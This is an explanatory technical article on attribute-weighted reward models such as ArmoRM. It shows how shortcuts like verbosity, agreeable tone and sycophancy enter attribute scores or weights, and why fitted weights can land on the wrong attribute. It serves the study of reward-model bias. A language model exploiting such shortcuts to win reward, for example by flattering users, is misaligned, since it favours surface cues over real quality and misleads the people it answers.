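# Shortcuts and rare attributes in attribute-weighted reward models

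## How an attribute-weighted reward model works and where a shortcut can enter

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to the ones people prefer. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate responses and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which a language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number without explaining it. An attribute-weighted reward model instead scores a response on several named attributes, such as correctness, verbosity or humor, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. This design is appealing because the weights seem to show what the model rewards, but how accurately they do so depends on where the scores and weights come from.

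### From a preference pair to a reward

Training starts from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a rater preferred. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives two correct times in one sentence. Response B runs to three paragraphs and gets one of the times wrong. The rater picks A. Developers ask for comparisons because people often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*).

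To turn such choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss,

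$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss on a single pair is 0.69 when the rewards tie and 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, and it keeps growing as the model gets the order more badly wrong. Dong and colleagues applied this recipe to Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a linear layer that outputs a single score, and then trained the whole network for one pass over a large mixture of public preference data.

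This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, which describes an Nvidia dataset of rated responses, that adding any function of the prompt to the reward gives an equivalent Bradley-Terry model. A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. The label also doesn't record why one response was preferred. Response A is both more correct and shorter than B, so a model can lower its loss on this pair by rewarding either property.

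*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls Bradley-Terry models "conventional" and compares them with generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. Attribute-weighted models mostly keep the Bradley-Terry rule and change what goes into $r$.

### Splitting the reward into attributes

The general form is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k(x)\, a_k(x,y)$$

The attribute predictor for attribute $k$ supplies the score $a_k$, and $w_k$ is the attribute weight, which may vary with the prompt or stay constant. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for mixture-of-experts reward models, in which several scoring modules ("experts") run side by side and a router sets their weights. The paper also defines an attribute's contribution to a decision as its weight times the difference in its score between the two responses. These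 contributions add up to the difference in reward.

The boiled egg shows how this works, with invented numbers and scores between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.60 |
| Verbosity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Humor | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Response A has a reward of 2.25 and B has 1.90. The Bradley-Terry rule converts this 0.35 difference into a 59% probability that a rater prefers A. Humor has by far the largest weight but doesn't affect the outcome, because neither response is funny. The size of a weight also depends on the attribute's scale. If the humor scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the same model would have a humor weight of 0.75.

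This pair would also be useless for learning the humor weight, because weights of 3, 0 and −10 all produce the same loss on it. Humor is a rare attribute here, meaning one that is seldom present in the training data or that seldom differs between the two responses in a pair. These two conditions are distinct. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the paper on HelpSteer2's predecessor, reports that humor averages 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the volunteer-built Open Assistant dataset, so most responses contain little of it. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, nearly every response is coherent, so coherence averages 3.64 out of 4 and has the smallest spread of the dataset's five attributes. Both averages describe single responses, but preference training depends on differences within pairs. An attribute can vary a good deal across a dataset while the two responses to any one prompt score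 about the same on it.

One way developers can obtain the scores is regression on human ratings. For the original HelpSteer, about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues then took the last hidden state of a Llama 2 model, the vector of numbers that the network computes just before its output, and attached a regression head to it for each attribute. HelpSteer2 uses a similar method, with at least three annotators per response. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model with a question about each attribute and use its answer as the score, as compositional preference models do. This saves the cost of human ratings, though the HelpSteer paper argues that unvalidated automated annotations are hard to trust. A third option is to train a separate small model for each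 attribute, as the PrefPalette system does.

The weights have just as many possible origins. Some developers set them by hand or by search. To train language models with their HelpSteer2 reward model, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined its attribute scores into a "goodness score" of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and gave complexity and verbosity zero weight. They chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943 in the HelpSteer2 dataset, so moving weight from one to the other would probably reorder few responses, and the larger weight on correctness doesn't show that it matters more.

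Weights can also come from preference labels. If the scores are already in place, putting the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[a_k(x,A) - a_k(x,B)]\Big),$$

which is a logistic regression of the label on the score differences, with the weights as its coefficients. To let the weights change with the prompt, developers can add a gate, a small network that computes a fresh set of weights for each prompt. An attention layer does a related job by matching each attribute's representation against the input and converting the strength of the match into a weight.

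In all these designs, a developer names the attributes before fitting the weights. Some recent models are trained first and the attributes are matched to their parts later. The mixture-of-experts model in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) is trained only on the binary preference loss, with no expert assigned to any attribute. For each attribute, the researchers then pick the expert whose 100 most strongly routed examples contain the highest proportion of that attribute. The expert's name is therefore inferred from correlations in the data.

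### ArmoRM step by step

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model. Its weights are public, and it is still a standard model to study. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, uses it as one of two test cases.

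Wang, Xiong and colleagues started with a Llama-3 8B Bradley-Terry reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained on overall preference. They removed its scoring layer and froze the rest of the network, which became the backbone. For any prompt and response, the backbone outputs one vector, the hidden state at the last token.

They then gathered absolute ratings from eight public datasets, which supply 19 attributes (the paper calls them objectives). Five come from HelpSteer and five from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 240,000 responses that GPT-4 rated for truthfulness, honesty and similar qualities. Five more concern computer code, and the remaining four are a safety label and three overall quality scores. The team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1 and kept similar attributes separate, such as helpfulness as judged by HelpSteer's human annotators and helpfulness as judged by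 GPT-4.

They fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs, one head per attribute, on top of the backbone by ordinary regression on these ratings. Because the backbone never changes, they could save its vectors once and fit the layer on a CPU. No response has ratings for all 19 attributes, so the regression skips missing ratings. As a result, the head for code complexity learned only from the about 50,000 examples in a programming dataset, yet the finished model applies it to every response on every subject.

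The last component is the gate, a network with three hidden layers that takes the backbone's vector for the prompt alone. A final softmax function makes the 19 weights non-negative and makes them sum to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on ten preference datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss and left the backbone and heads unchanged. They multiplied the reward by an adjustable factor β, initially 100. Rewards are very small because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1, and *reward-lens* measured average gaps between paired responses of only 0.02 to 0.10. Without β, a gap of 0.10 would give the higher-scoring response a 52% probability of being preferred. With β at 100, even a gap of 0.02 gives it an 88% probability.

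ArmoRM was accurate for its size, scoring 89.0 on RewardBench against 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. In the published version of the paper, Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the gate with a single set of learned weights for all prompts, and the score fell to 84.9. Most of the loss came from the benchmark's category of difficult chat pairs, where accuracy dropped from 76.8 to 62.3. Prompt-dependent weights therefore help predict preferences. But RewardBench only measures how often the preferred response gets the higher reward, so a model could score just as well even if its heads didn't measure the attributes they are named after.

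All 19 heads take the same vector as input. If $h(x,y)$ is that vector and $u_k$ holds the coefficients of head $k$, then $a_k = u_k \cdot h(x,y)$, and the entire reward for a given prompt reduces to

$$R(x,y) = \Big(\sum_k w_k(x)\,u_k\Big) \cdot h(x,y).$$

The 19 attribute scores are therefore different weighted sums of the same features, which Dong and colleagues had already trained to separate preferred from rejected responses. Information that helped with that task is likely to be prominent in the feature vector, including length or tone wherever they correlated with the preference label. An honesty head fitted afterwards may pick up a good deal of general preference along with honesty. Leakage is this presence of information in an attribute's score beyond the named attribute. A rare attribute such as humor may also be hard to extract from the features, because preference training would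 have done little to make it accessible if it seldom decided a preference. The original language model may have represented humor well enough anyway, but we can't tell from the architecture alone.

The ArmoRM model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues), gives an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the response is a bare list of nine words. Human annotators rated the response 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 on HelpSteer's five attributes, and the corresponding heads come reasonably close, predicting 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The three largest weights by magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The verbosity weight can be negative because the model subtracts a verbosity penalty from its other scores. It is hard to see why code complexity should get the most weight on a vocabulary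 question. Perhaps that head measures a broader kind of elaboration when the response contains no code, or perhaps the gate learned that weighting it improves predictions on similar prompts for reasons unrelated to complexity. One example cannot show which explanation is right.

### Two entry points for a shortcut

Both explanations are cases of shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped positions, because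 it had learned to classify by location instead of shape. Testing on more images with the original layout could not have revealed this, since classifying by location or by shape gives the same answers on them. Below, "shortcut" means the feature such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) state in *DynaCF* that reward models trained on preference pairs often exploit superficial cues instead of learning response quality. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, list verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among these cues. They describe a response as a combination of spurious features and features that carry the desired traits. The reward should depend only on the desired traits, but a model can reduce the Bradley-Terry loss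 just as readily by using spurious features that match the labels to widen the reward gap between responses. If most preferred responses in the training data agree with the user, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and it will then misjudge pairs in which the better response disagrees.

A shortcut can enter an attribute-weighted reward model through either the attribute scores or the weights, whereas an ordinary reward model has only one score for a shortcut to distort.

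A predictor shortcut enters through the attribute score, when the predictor measures something other than the attribute it is named for. Suppose that jokes in the humor predictor's training data appeared mostly in long, chatty responses, so the predictor partly tracks length. It now gives B, the long response about eggs, a humor score of 0.4 instead of 0.1. With a weight of 3.0, this adds 0.9 to B's reward and turns A's lead of 0.35 into a deficit of 0.55. The model therefore scores the wrong answer higher, and a breakdown by attribute shows humor as the reason, even though neither response contains a joke.

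In a weight shortcut, every predictor measures what it should, but the weight on one attribute reflects the effect of another feature. Suppose raters like responses that cite a source, the model has no attribute for citations, and longer responses in the training pairs cite more sources. Fitting the weights to the raters' choices will then tend to give verbosity a positive weight, even if the verbosity score is accurate and the raters are indifferent to length. A gate can also introduce a shortcut by detecting from the prompt which dataset a question resembles and giving more weight to whichever head happened to separate the responses in that dataset. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in a medical classifier that identified the hospital an X-ray came from and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia, without learning much about pneumonia itself.

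Predictor shortcuts and weight shortcuts need different checks and fixes. Comparing a predictor's scores with human ratings can expose a predictor shortcut, provided the rated responses include cases where either the attribute or the feature that usually accompanies it is present without the other. This comparison cannot reveal a weight shortcut, because the predictor's scores are correct in that case. Refitting the weights on better-balanced preference pairs can fix a weight shortcut, but it does not correct a faulty predictor.

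Adding an attribute for a suspected shortcut does not by itself keep the shortcut out of the other scores. The HelpSteer2 paper argues that training a reward model explicitly on verbosity lets it distinguish verbosity from overall quality. The argument has some merit, especially in HelpSteer2, where rated verbosity and helpfulness correlate at only 0.06. But the regression loss does not prevent the helpfulness head from using length wherever length predicts the helpfulness ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues included verbosity among their 19 attributes and still found that most of the others were highly correlated with it.

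Wang, Xiong and colleagues illustrate the main argument for readable weights with a hypothetical reward model that scores a response 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length. Anyone who saw that split would recognize a bias toward long responses and could correct it by basing the reward on helpfulness alone. This works if the helpfulness score doesn't itself reflect length. If half of that score does reflect length, the true split is 20% helpfulness and 80% length, and half of the corrected model's reward still depends on length. A weight shortcut would cause a different problem. If the weight on length was standing in for citations, removing it would also remove the only part of the reward that tracked them.

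Contributions are a better guide than weights to what drove a particular decision. Wang, Mu and colleagues stress that routing weights show which prompts an expert receives, not how it scores the responses, and the humor row in the egg example shows that a large weight can be misleading. But a contribution is a weight multiplied by a score difference, so a fault in either affects it. Wang, Mu and colleagues also caution that their method cannot guarantee that an expert corresponds to a clean or meaningful dimension of preference, and that it may miss patterns that are weakly represented in the training data, as rare attributes usually are.

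## Theory of why a fitted weight can land on the wrong attribute

Fitting attribute weights to preference labels is a form of regression, and statisticians have long known how regression coefficients can mislead. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall treated Bradley-Terry scores as a linear combination of features in 1973, and Böckenholt recast the model as a special kind of logistic regression in 1988. Results from epidemiology and psychology about noisy and missing variables therefore also apply to attribute weights. Rare attributes and differences in topic cause further problems.

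The worked examples below use invented data. Each variable is the difference between the two responses in a pair, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences. Unless stated otherwise, these differences have mean 0 and variance 1.

### A noisy attribute score

Suppose raters care only about quality, $q$. Length, $\ell$, has no effect on their choices, but better responses tend to be longer, so the two correlate at 0.5. (Measured correlations vary by attribute and dataset.) The attribute predictor doesn't observe quality directly. It outputs $a = q + e$, where $e$ is random noise that has the same variance as quality and is unrelated to both quality and length. The developer looks for the weights on $a$ and $\ell$ that best reproduce the raters' true utility, which is simply $q$. Least squares picks the weights that minimize $\mathbb{E}[(q - w_a a - w_\ell \ell)^2]$, and setting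 both derivatives to zero gives

$$2\,w_a + 0.5\,w_\ell = 1, \qquad 0.5\,w_a + w_\ell = 0.5.$$

The 2 is the variance of the predictor's score, half of it from quality and half from noise. The 1 on the right is the covariance of that score with quality, and the 0.5s are covariances with length. From the second equation, $w_\ell = 0.5 - 0.5\,w_a$. Substituting this into the first gives $1.75\,w_a = 0.75$, so

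$$w_a = \frac{0.75}{1.75} \approx 0.43, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{0.5}{1.75} \approx 0.29.$$

The correct weights are 1 for the attribute and 0 for length. The attribute's fitted weight is less than half its correct value, and length has a nonzero weight even though no rater cares about it.

The regression is working correctly when it gives weight to length. If two responses get the same attribute score but one is longer, the longer one is probably better, because the score is noisy and length provides some of the information lost to the noise. Together, the attribute score and length explain 57% of the variance in quality, compared with 50% for the attribute score alone. A developer who judged the model by its predictions would therefore have good reason to keep length in it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies how to remove such biases from reward models, likewise describes surface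 cues that "genuinely predict the chosen response" in the training data.

The same calculation works for other values. If length and quality correlate at $\rho$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, then

$$w_a = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\tau^2}, \qquad w_\ell = \rho\,(1-w_a).$$

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) gives a more general form of the first expression. The numerator in that form is the part of the attribute's variance that the other variables cannot predict, so the better they predict the attribute, the more weight it loses. The second expression is a special case of the calibration matrix that Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) use in *mecor* to calculate how noise in one variable shifts the coefficient of another that has no noise. The table applies both formulas with the correlation fixed at 0.5. Reliability is the share of the score's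 variance that comes from the true attribute.

| Reliability of the attribute score | Noise variance | Weight on the attribute | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A reliability of 0.5 is plausible because the relevant reliability is that of the difference within a pair, which is usually lower than that of a single score. Suppose a predictor has a reliability of 0.8 on single responses, and the true qualities of two responses to the same prompt correlate at 0.75. Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the true quality, because the responses share it, but the noise variances add. If the true quality of a single response has variance 1, the difference has a true variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.5, so its reliability is 0.5.

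The direction of the error depends on the data. According to *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, errors in one variable can bias the coefficients of others in either direction. If better responses tended to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.5, length would get a weight of −0.29 and the model would appear to penalize verbosity. Jerzak and Jessee also show that rescaling a noisy score to unit variance makes the loss of weight look smaller. In the main example, rescaling would raise the attribute's weight from 0.43 to 0.61 and leave the weight on length at 0.29, without changing the model's predictions.

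A reward can depend on length even when its weight on length is zero. Suppose the predictor also leaks length, so that it outputs $a = q + \tfrac{2}{3}\ell + e$. The best predictions don't change, because the regression has the same information. But the fitted weights are now 0.43 on the attribute and exactly 0 on length. The reward's entire dependence on length now comes through the attribute score, so it can't be seen in the weights. With more leakage, the weight on length turns negative, even though raters don't mind long responses.

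Collecting more preference pairs does not solve the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The association disappears when a regression controls for recorded temperature, but remains when it controls for people's subjective ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.4. In 92% of 10,000 simulations with 120 observations each, the regression using subjective ratings wrongly found that ice cream sales predicted deaths. Larger samples made such errors more frequent because they allow a regression to detect a small misattributed effect. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false positive rate of 76% at a reliability of 0.4 and 25% at 0.8, instead of the expected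 5%. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so a small standard error on a length weight is weak evidence that raters care about length.

Logistic regression, which developers use when they have labels rather than utilities, is biased in the same direction as least squares but by different amounts. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, explain that this bias has no exact formula, although the linear one is approximately right when the effect is small to moderate or the noise is small. For normally distributed variables, a standard approximation replaces the logistic function with a rescaled normal distribution function. If quality has a true logistic weight of 1, this gives fitted weights of about 0.40 for the attribute and 0.27 for length. If the true weight is 2,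 the fitted weights are about 0.68 and 0.45, whereas doubling the least-squares results would give 0.86 and 0.57. In both cases, length gets about two thirds as much weight as the attribute, as it does under least squares.

This also limits how well developers can repair the weights afterwards. In a linear model with one predictor, dividing the coefficient by the reliability recovers the true value. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) applies this correction to a non-linear model and describes it as a first-order approximation that may overcorrect. In simulations of logistic regression, *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) found that a related correction instead left estimates too low when the true weight was 2 and the reliability was 0.5. Any such correction also needs an estimate of the noise, for example from repeated measurements, and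 usually assumes that the noise is random, which is not true of a predictor that leaks length.

Reducing the noise is more dependable. If two predictors of the same attribute had independent errors, averaging them would cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on length from 0.29 to 0.20. But two language models prompted with the same question may well share errors, and averaging their predictions would then help less.

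### A missing attribute

In the earlier case, raters like citations but the model has no attribute for them. Suppose the raters' utility is correctness plus 0.5 times the number of citations, and the model scores only correctness and length, both without error. The number of citations has a correlation of 0.6 with length and zero with correctness. If correctness and length are also uncorrelated, least squares gives correctness its proper weight of 1 and gives length a weight of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

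The general rule is

$$w_k^{\text{fitted}} = w_k^{\text{true}} + \gamma\,\delta_k,$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of the missing attribute and $\delta_k$ is the coefficient of attribute $k$ in a regression that predicts the missing attribute from the ones in the model. This rule can give surprising results. Suppose that correctness and length correlate at 0.5, with everything else as before. The best prediction of citations is then $0.8 \times \text{length} - 0.4 \times \text{correctness}$, because a response that is long without being especially correct is more likely to owe its length to citations. The fitted weights become 0.4 for length and 0.8 for correctness. Correctness has lost a fifth of its weight even though its score is perfect and it has no correlation with the missing attribute.

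Noise in a predictor has much the same effect as a missing attribute. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) draws this connection between attenuation and unmeasured variables. In the earlier example, true quality equals the predictor's score minus its noise. The model has no separate variable for the noise, so the rule above applies with $\gamma = -1$. A regression predicting the noise gives the attribute score a coefficient of 0.57 and length a coefficient of −0.29. Subtracting these from the true weights of 1 and 0 gives 0.43 and 0.29 again. A more accurate predictor reduces the shift caused by noise, but not the shift caused by an attribute that the developer never named.

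Research on length bias in ordinary reward models suggests that missing attributes are a realistic concern. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounding factor and assumes that the learner does not observe the features that cause human preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites work arguing that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and that it helps to separate how desirable a response is from how much information it contains. If length stands in for information, as it can for citations, forcing its weight to zero would discard something raters wanted. This may partly explain why, according to the same paper, existing corrections often go too far and hurt performance. The paper's own goal is narrower than indifference to length, since it aims only to prevent verbosity alone from leading a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer.

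In logistic regression, omitting an attribute shrinks every other attribute's weight, even if the omitted one is uncorrelated with the rest, because it makes choices look more random. Omitting an unrelated, normally distributed attribute with a standardized weight of 1 reduces another attribute's weight from 1 to about 0.86, according to an approximation of the kind found in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014). If the omitted weight is 2, the other weight falls to about 0.65. All the weights in one regression shrink by roughly the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. But comparisons of raw weights between datasets, or between prompts that a gate treats differently, are less reliable. Correctness could get a smaller weight on creative writing than on arithmetic just because raters of creative writing also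 respond to many things the model doesn't score.

### A rare attribute

Noisy scores and omitted attributes bias the weights no matter how much data a developer has. When an attribute is rare, the data contain too little information to determine its weight well, even if its score is accurate and no attribute is omitted.

Consider a binary attribute such as "contains a joke" and a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs. The score difference is 0 when both responses contain a joke or neither does, and +1 or −1 otherwise. Only pairs with a nonzero difference tell the regression anything about the weight. Each of them contributes $p(1-p)$ to what statisticians call the Fisher information, where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers response A. This product is never larger than 1/4. If a fraction $f$ of $n$ pairs differ on the attribute, the standard error of its weight is therefore at least

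$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n f/4}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n f}}.$$

For an attribute that differs in half the pairs, this minimum standard error is 0.028. For one that differs in 0.5% of them, or 50 pairs, it is 0.28. Lowering the second figure to the first would take a dataset of a million pairs. The actual standard error is higher than the minimum when the attribute matters a lot, because raters' choices become more predictable and each pair provides less information about the exact weight. With 50 differing pairs and a true weight of 2, the standard error is about 0.44, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.1 to 2.9.

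Rarity also limits how much learning an attribute lowers the average loss. A weight of 2 on humor means that the funnier response wins 88% of the time when everything else is equal. Knowing this lowers the expected Bradley-Terry loss from 0.693 to 0.365 nats on a pair that differs in humor, but only 0.5% of pairs do, so the average loss falls by just 0.0016. Suppose length has a weight of only 0.3 on a standardized difference, so that a response longer by one standard deviation wins 57% of the time. This effect is much weaker, but it applies to nearly every pair, so learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.011, between six and seven times as much.

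A logistic regression with accurate scores for both humor and length, trained until it converges, would still recover both weights apart from sampling error. The difference between these figures matters when something restricts training. For example, developers often add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. With a penalty of 0.005 times the square of each weight, the humor weight would fall from 2 to 0.17, while the length weight would fall only from 0.30 to 0.29. The humor effect is strong, but it appears in too few pairs for the improvement in fit to outweigh the penalty on a large weight.

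Stopping training early has a similar effect. When all the weights start at zero, the initial gradient is about 0.073 for length and 0.0019 for humor, so ordinary gradient descent at first raises the length weight 38 times as fast. Optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter can narrow this gap. But developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data, as Dong and colleagues did, and that pass would include just 50 informative examples of humor. The same imbalance helps explain why a backbone trained on preferences, like ArmoRM's, may represent humor poorly.

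A rare attribute is also especially vulnerable to errors in its predictor. Suppose the humor predictor detects 90% of the real differences in humor and gives a false positive in 2% of the other pairs. Since real differences occur in only 0.5% of pairs, more than four in five of its positives are false. If the false positives are unrelated to preference, the fitted humor weight will be about 0.28 instead of 2. If they tend to mark the longer response as funnier, the weight will mostly reflect how raters feel about length.

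Chance alone can create such a link. If humor and length are unrelated, the funnier response will also be the longer one in about 25 of 50 pairs that differ in humor. But a split of 32 to 18 or more uneven, in either direction, will occur about 1 time in 15. In a model with several rare attributes and several possible shortcuts, some coincidence of this size is likely, and a predictor trained on those examples could learn it. With 5,000 pairs, a split this uneven in proportion would almost never occur by chance.

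Scarce attribute ratings make this problem worse. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that detailed attribute ratings are harder to collect than preference labels, and that models trained on them often perform poorly. An attribute that is rare in preference pairs may be equally rare in the smaller set of rated responses used to train its predictor.

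### Topic

Topic works differently because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so adding a function of the prompt to the reward doesn't change a Bradley-Terry model's predictions. For example, a model could give every response to a cooking question 10 extra points without changing any predicted preference. Topic must therefore influence preferences in some other way.

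A gate multiplies score differences by weights that depend on the prompt, which can make the missing-attribute problem worse. Suppose half the training pairs concern coding and half concern medicine, and one response in each pair is one unit longer than the other. The longer response wins 70% of the time on coding prompts, perhaps because longer answers include tests that no attribute scores. On medical prompts, length makes no difference. A single weight fitted to all prompts would be 0.41, whereas a gate can predict the training labels better by giving length a weight of 0.85 on coding prompts and 0 on medical ones. But if one response to a new coding prompt is a unit shorter and more correct, with correctness contributing 0.6 in its favor, the gated model picks the longer response because 0.85 is greater than 0.6. The single-weight model picks the shorter, more correct one because 0.41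 is less than 0.6.

A weight can also land on the wrong attribute when developers train the attribute predictors on ratings of single responses. Attribute regression, which Zhang and colleagues set beside the Bradley-Terry loss, fits each response's rating separately. The topic's effect on ratings therefore doesn't cancel as it would in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, and a predictor can lower its error just by recognizing the topic.

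Suppose raters score humor from 0 to 4, and responses average 2 on storytelling prompts and 0.2 on tax prompts, with equal numbers of each. The variance between topics is 0.81. If the variance within each topic is 0.2, a predictor that always outputs the topic average will explain 80% of the variance in the ratings and correlate with them at 0.90. Despite this high correlation, the predictor can't help choose between two responses to the same prompt, because it gives them the same score.

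A real predictor takes the prompt and response together, so its score would probably depend at least partly on the response. It may detect storytelling from words that can appear in an answer to any question. A tax answer that opens with an anecdote could then get a higher humor score than one that doesn't, whether or not the anecdote is funny. The effect of topic no longer cancels when the two answers are compared, because one resembles a story more than the other. Developers can look for this problem by checking whether differences in predicted scores match differences in human ratings for responses to the same prompt, since a correlation across all prompts can hide it.

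Topic could affect ArmoRM through both routes, because its 19 heads are trained by regression on absolute ratings and its gate takes the prompt as input. Either effect may be small in practice.

### Entropy as a guide to reliability

If fitted weights are so easy to distort, developers might prefer to set them by some other rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out an attribute's ratings are. If a rating takes value $v$ with probability $p_v$, its entropy is

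$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy is 0 when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Li and colleagues selected ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on each. Ratings with higher entropy tended to be less accurate at predicting which response humans preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 in the combined data, and −0.84 and −0.96 in its two component datasets.

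ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty and has a default value of 2. Calculating these weights requires no further training once the ratings exist. They are also gentler than the exponential might suggest. On a five-point scale with natural logarithms, the lowest-entropy rule possible gets only 2.2 times the weight of the highest-entropy one.

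Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about what Bradley-Terry training would do to a high-entropy rule. It assumes that gradient descent fits a fixed set of weights starting at or near zero, and that the rule is "maximally entropic", which the theorem explains as not rating correct responses higher than incorrect ones. The conclusion is that the rule's gradient stays near zero and its weight remains small. To see why, let $z_i$ be +1 or −1 depending on which response in pair $i$ was better, let $\Delta_{k,i}$ be the difference in rule $k$'s ratings, and let $G_i$ be the current difference in reward. The gradient is

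$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\sum_i z_i\,\sigma(-z_i G_i)\,\Delta_{k,i}.$$

When all the weights are zero, each $\sigma$ term equals 1/2, so the gradient for a rule's weight is proportional to the total amount by which the rule rates preferred responses above rejected ones. If the rule rates responses at random, these differences cancel out on average, and the gradient does not push its weight in either direction.

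This reasoning is sound for a rule whose ratings are pure noise, but a rule can have high entropy without being noise. For example, if a binary rule gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0, half of its ratings are 1s, so its entropy is as high as a binary rating allows. Yet the rule identifies the preferred response every time, and Bradley-Terry training would give it a large weight. The theorem's conclusion follows from the ratings being unrelated to preference, which cannot be determined from entropy alone.

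A rule can get a nonzero weight even if it doesn't predict preference by itself. If a quality score equals true quality plus length, and the two are unrelated, length alone doesn't predict which response is better. But subtracting length from the score recovers quality exactly, so least squares gives length a weight of −1. Guaranteeing that a rule's weight stays near zero therefore requires that its ratings also be unrelated to the errors in predictions made from the other rules. In a remark after the theorem, Li and colleagues extend the argument to rules with a large noisy component, whose gradients they expect to be weaker. Noise also reduces an attribute's weight in the measurement error example, but a correlated attribute can gain some of the lost weight.

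Li and colleagues tested ENCORE on the five safety tasks in RewardBench. They compared it with other ways of weighting the same kind of multi-rule model, using two starting models.

| Weights | Accuracy, Llama3.1-8B with Skywork initialization | Accuracy, FsfairX-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Learned gate | 86.0 | not reported |
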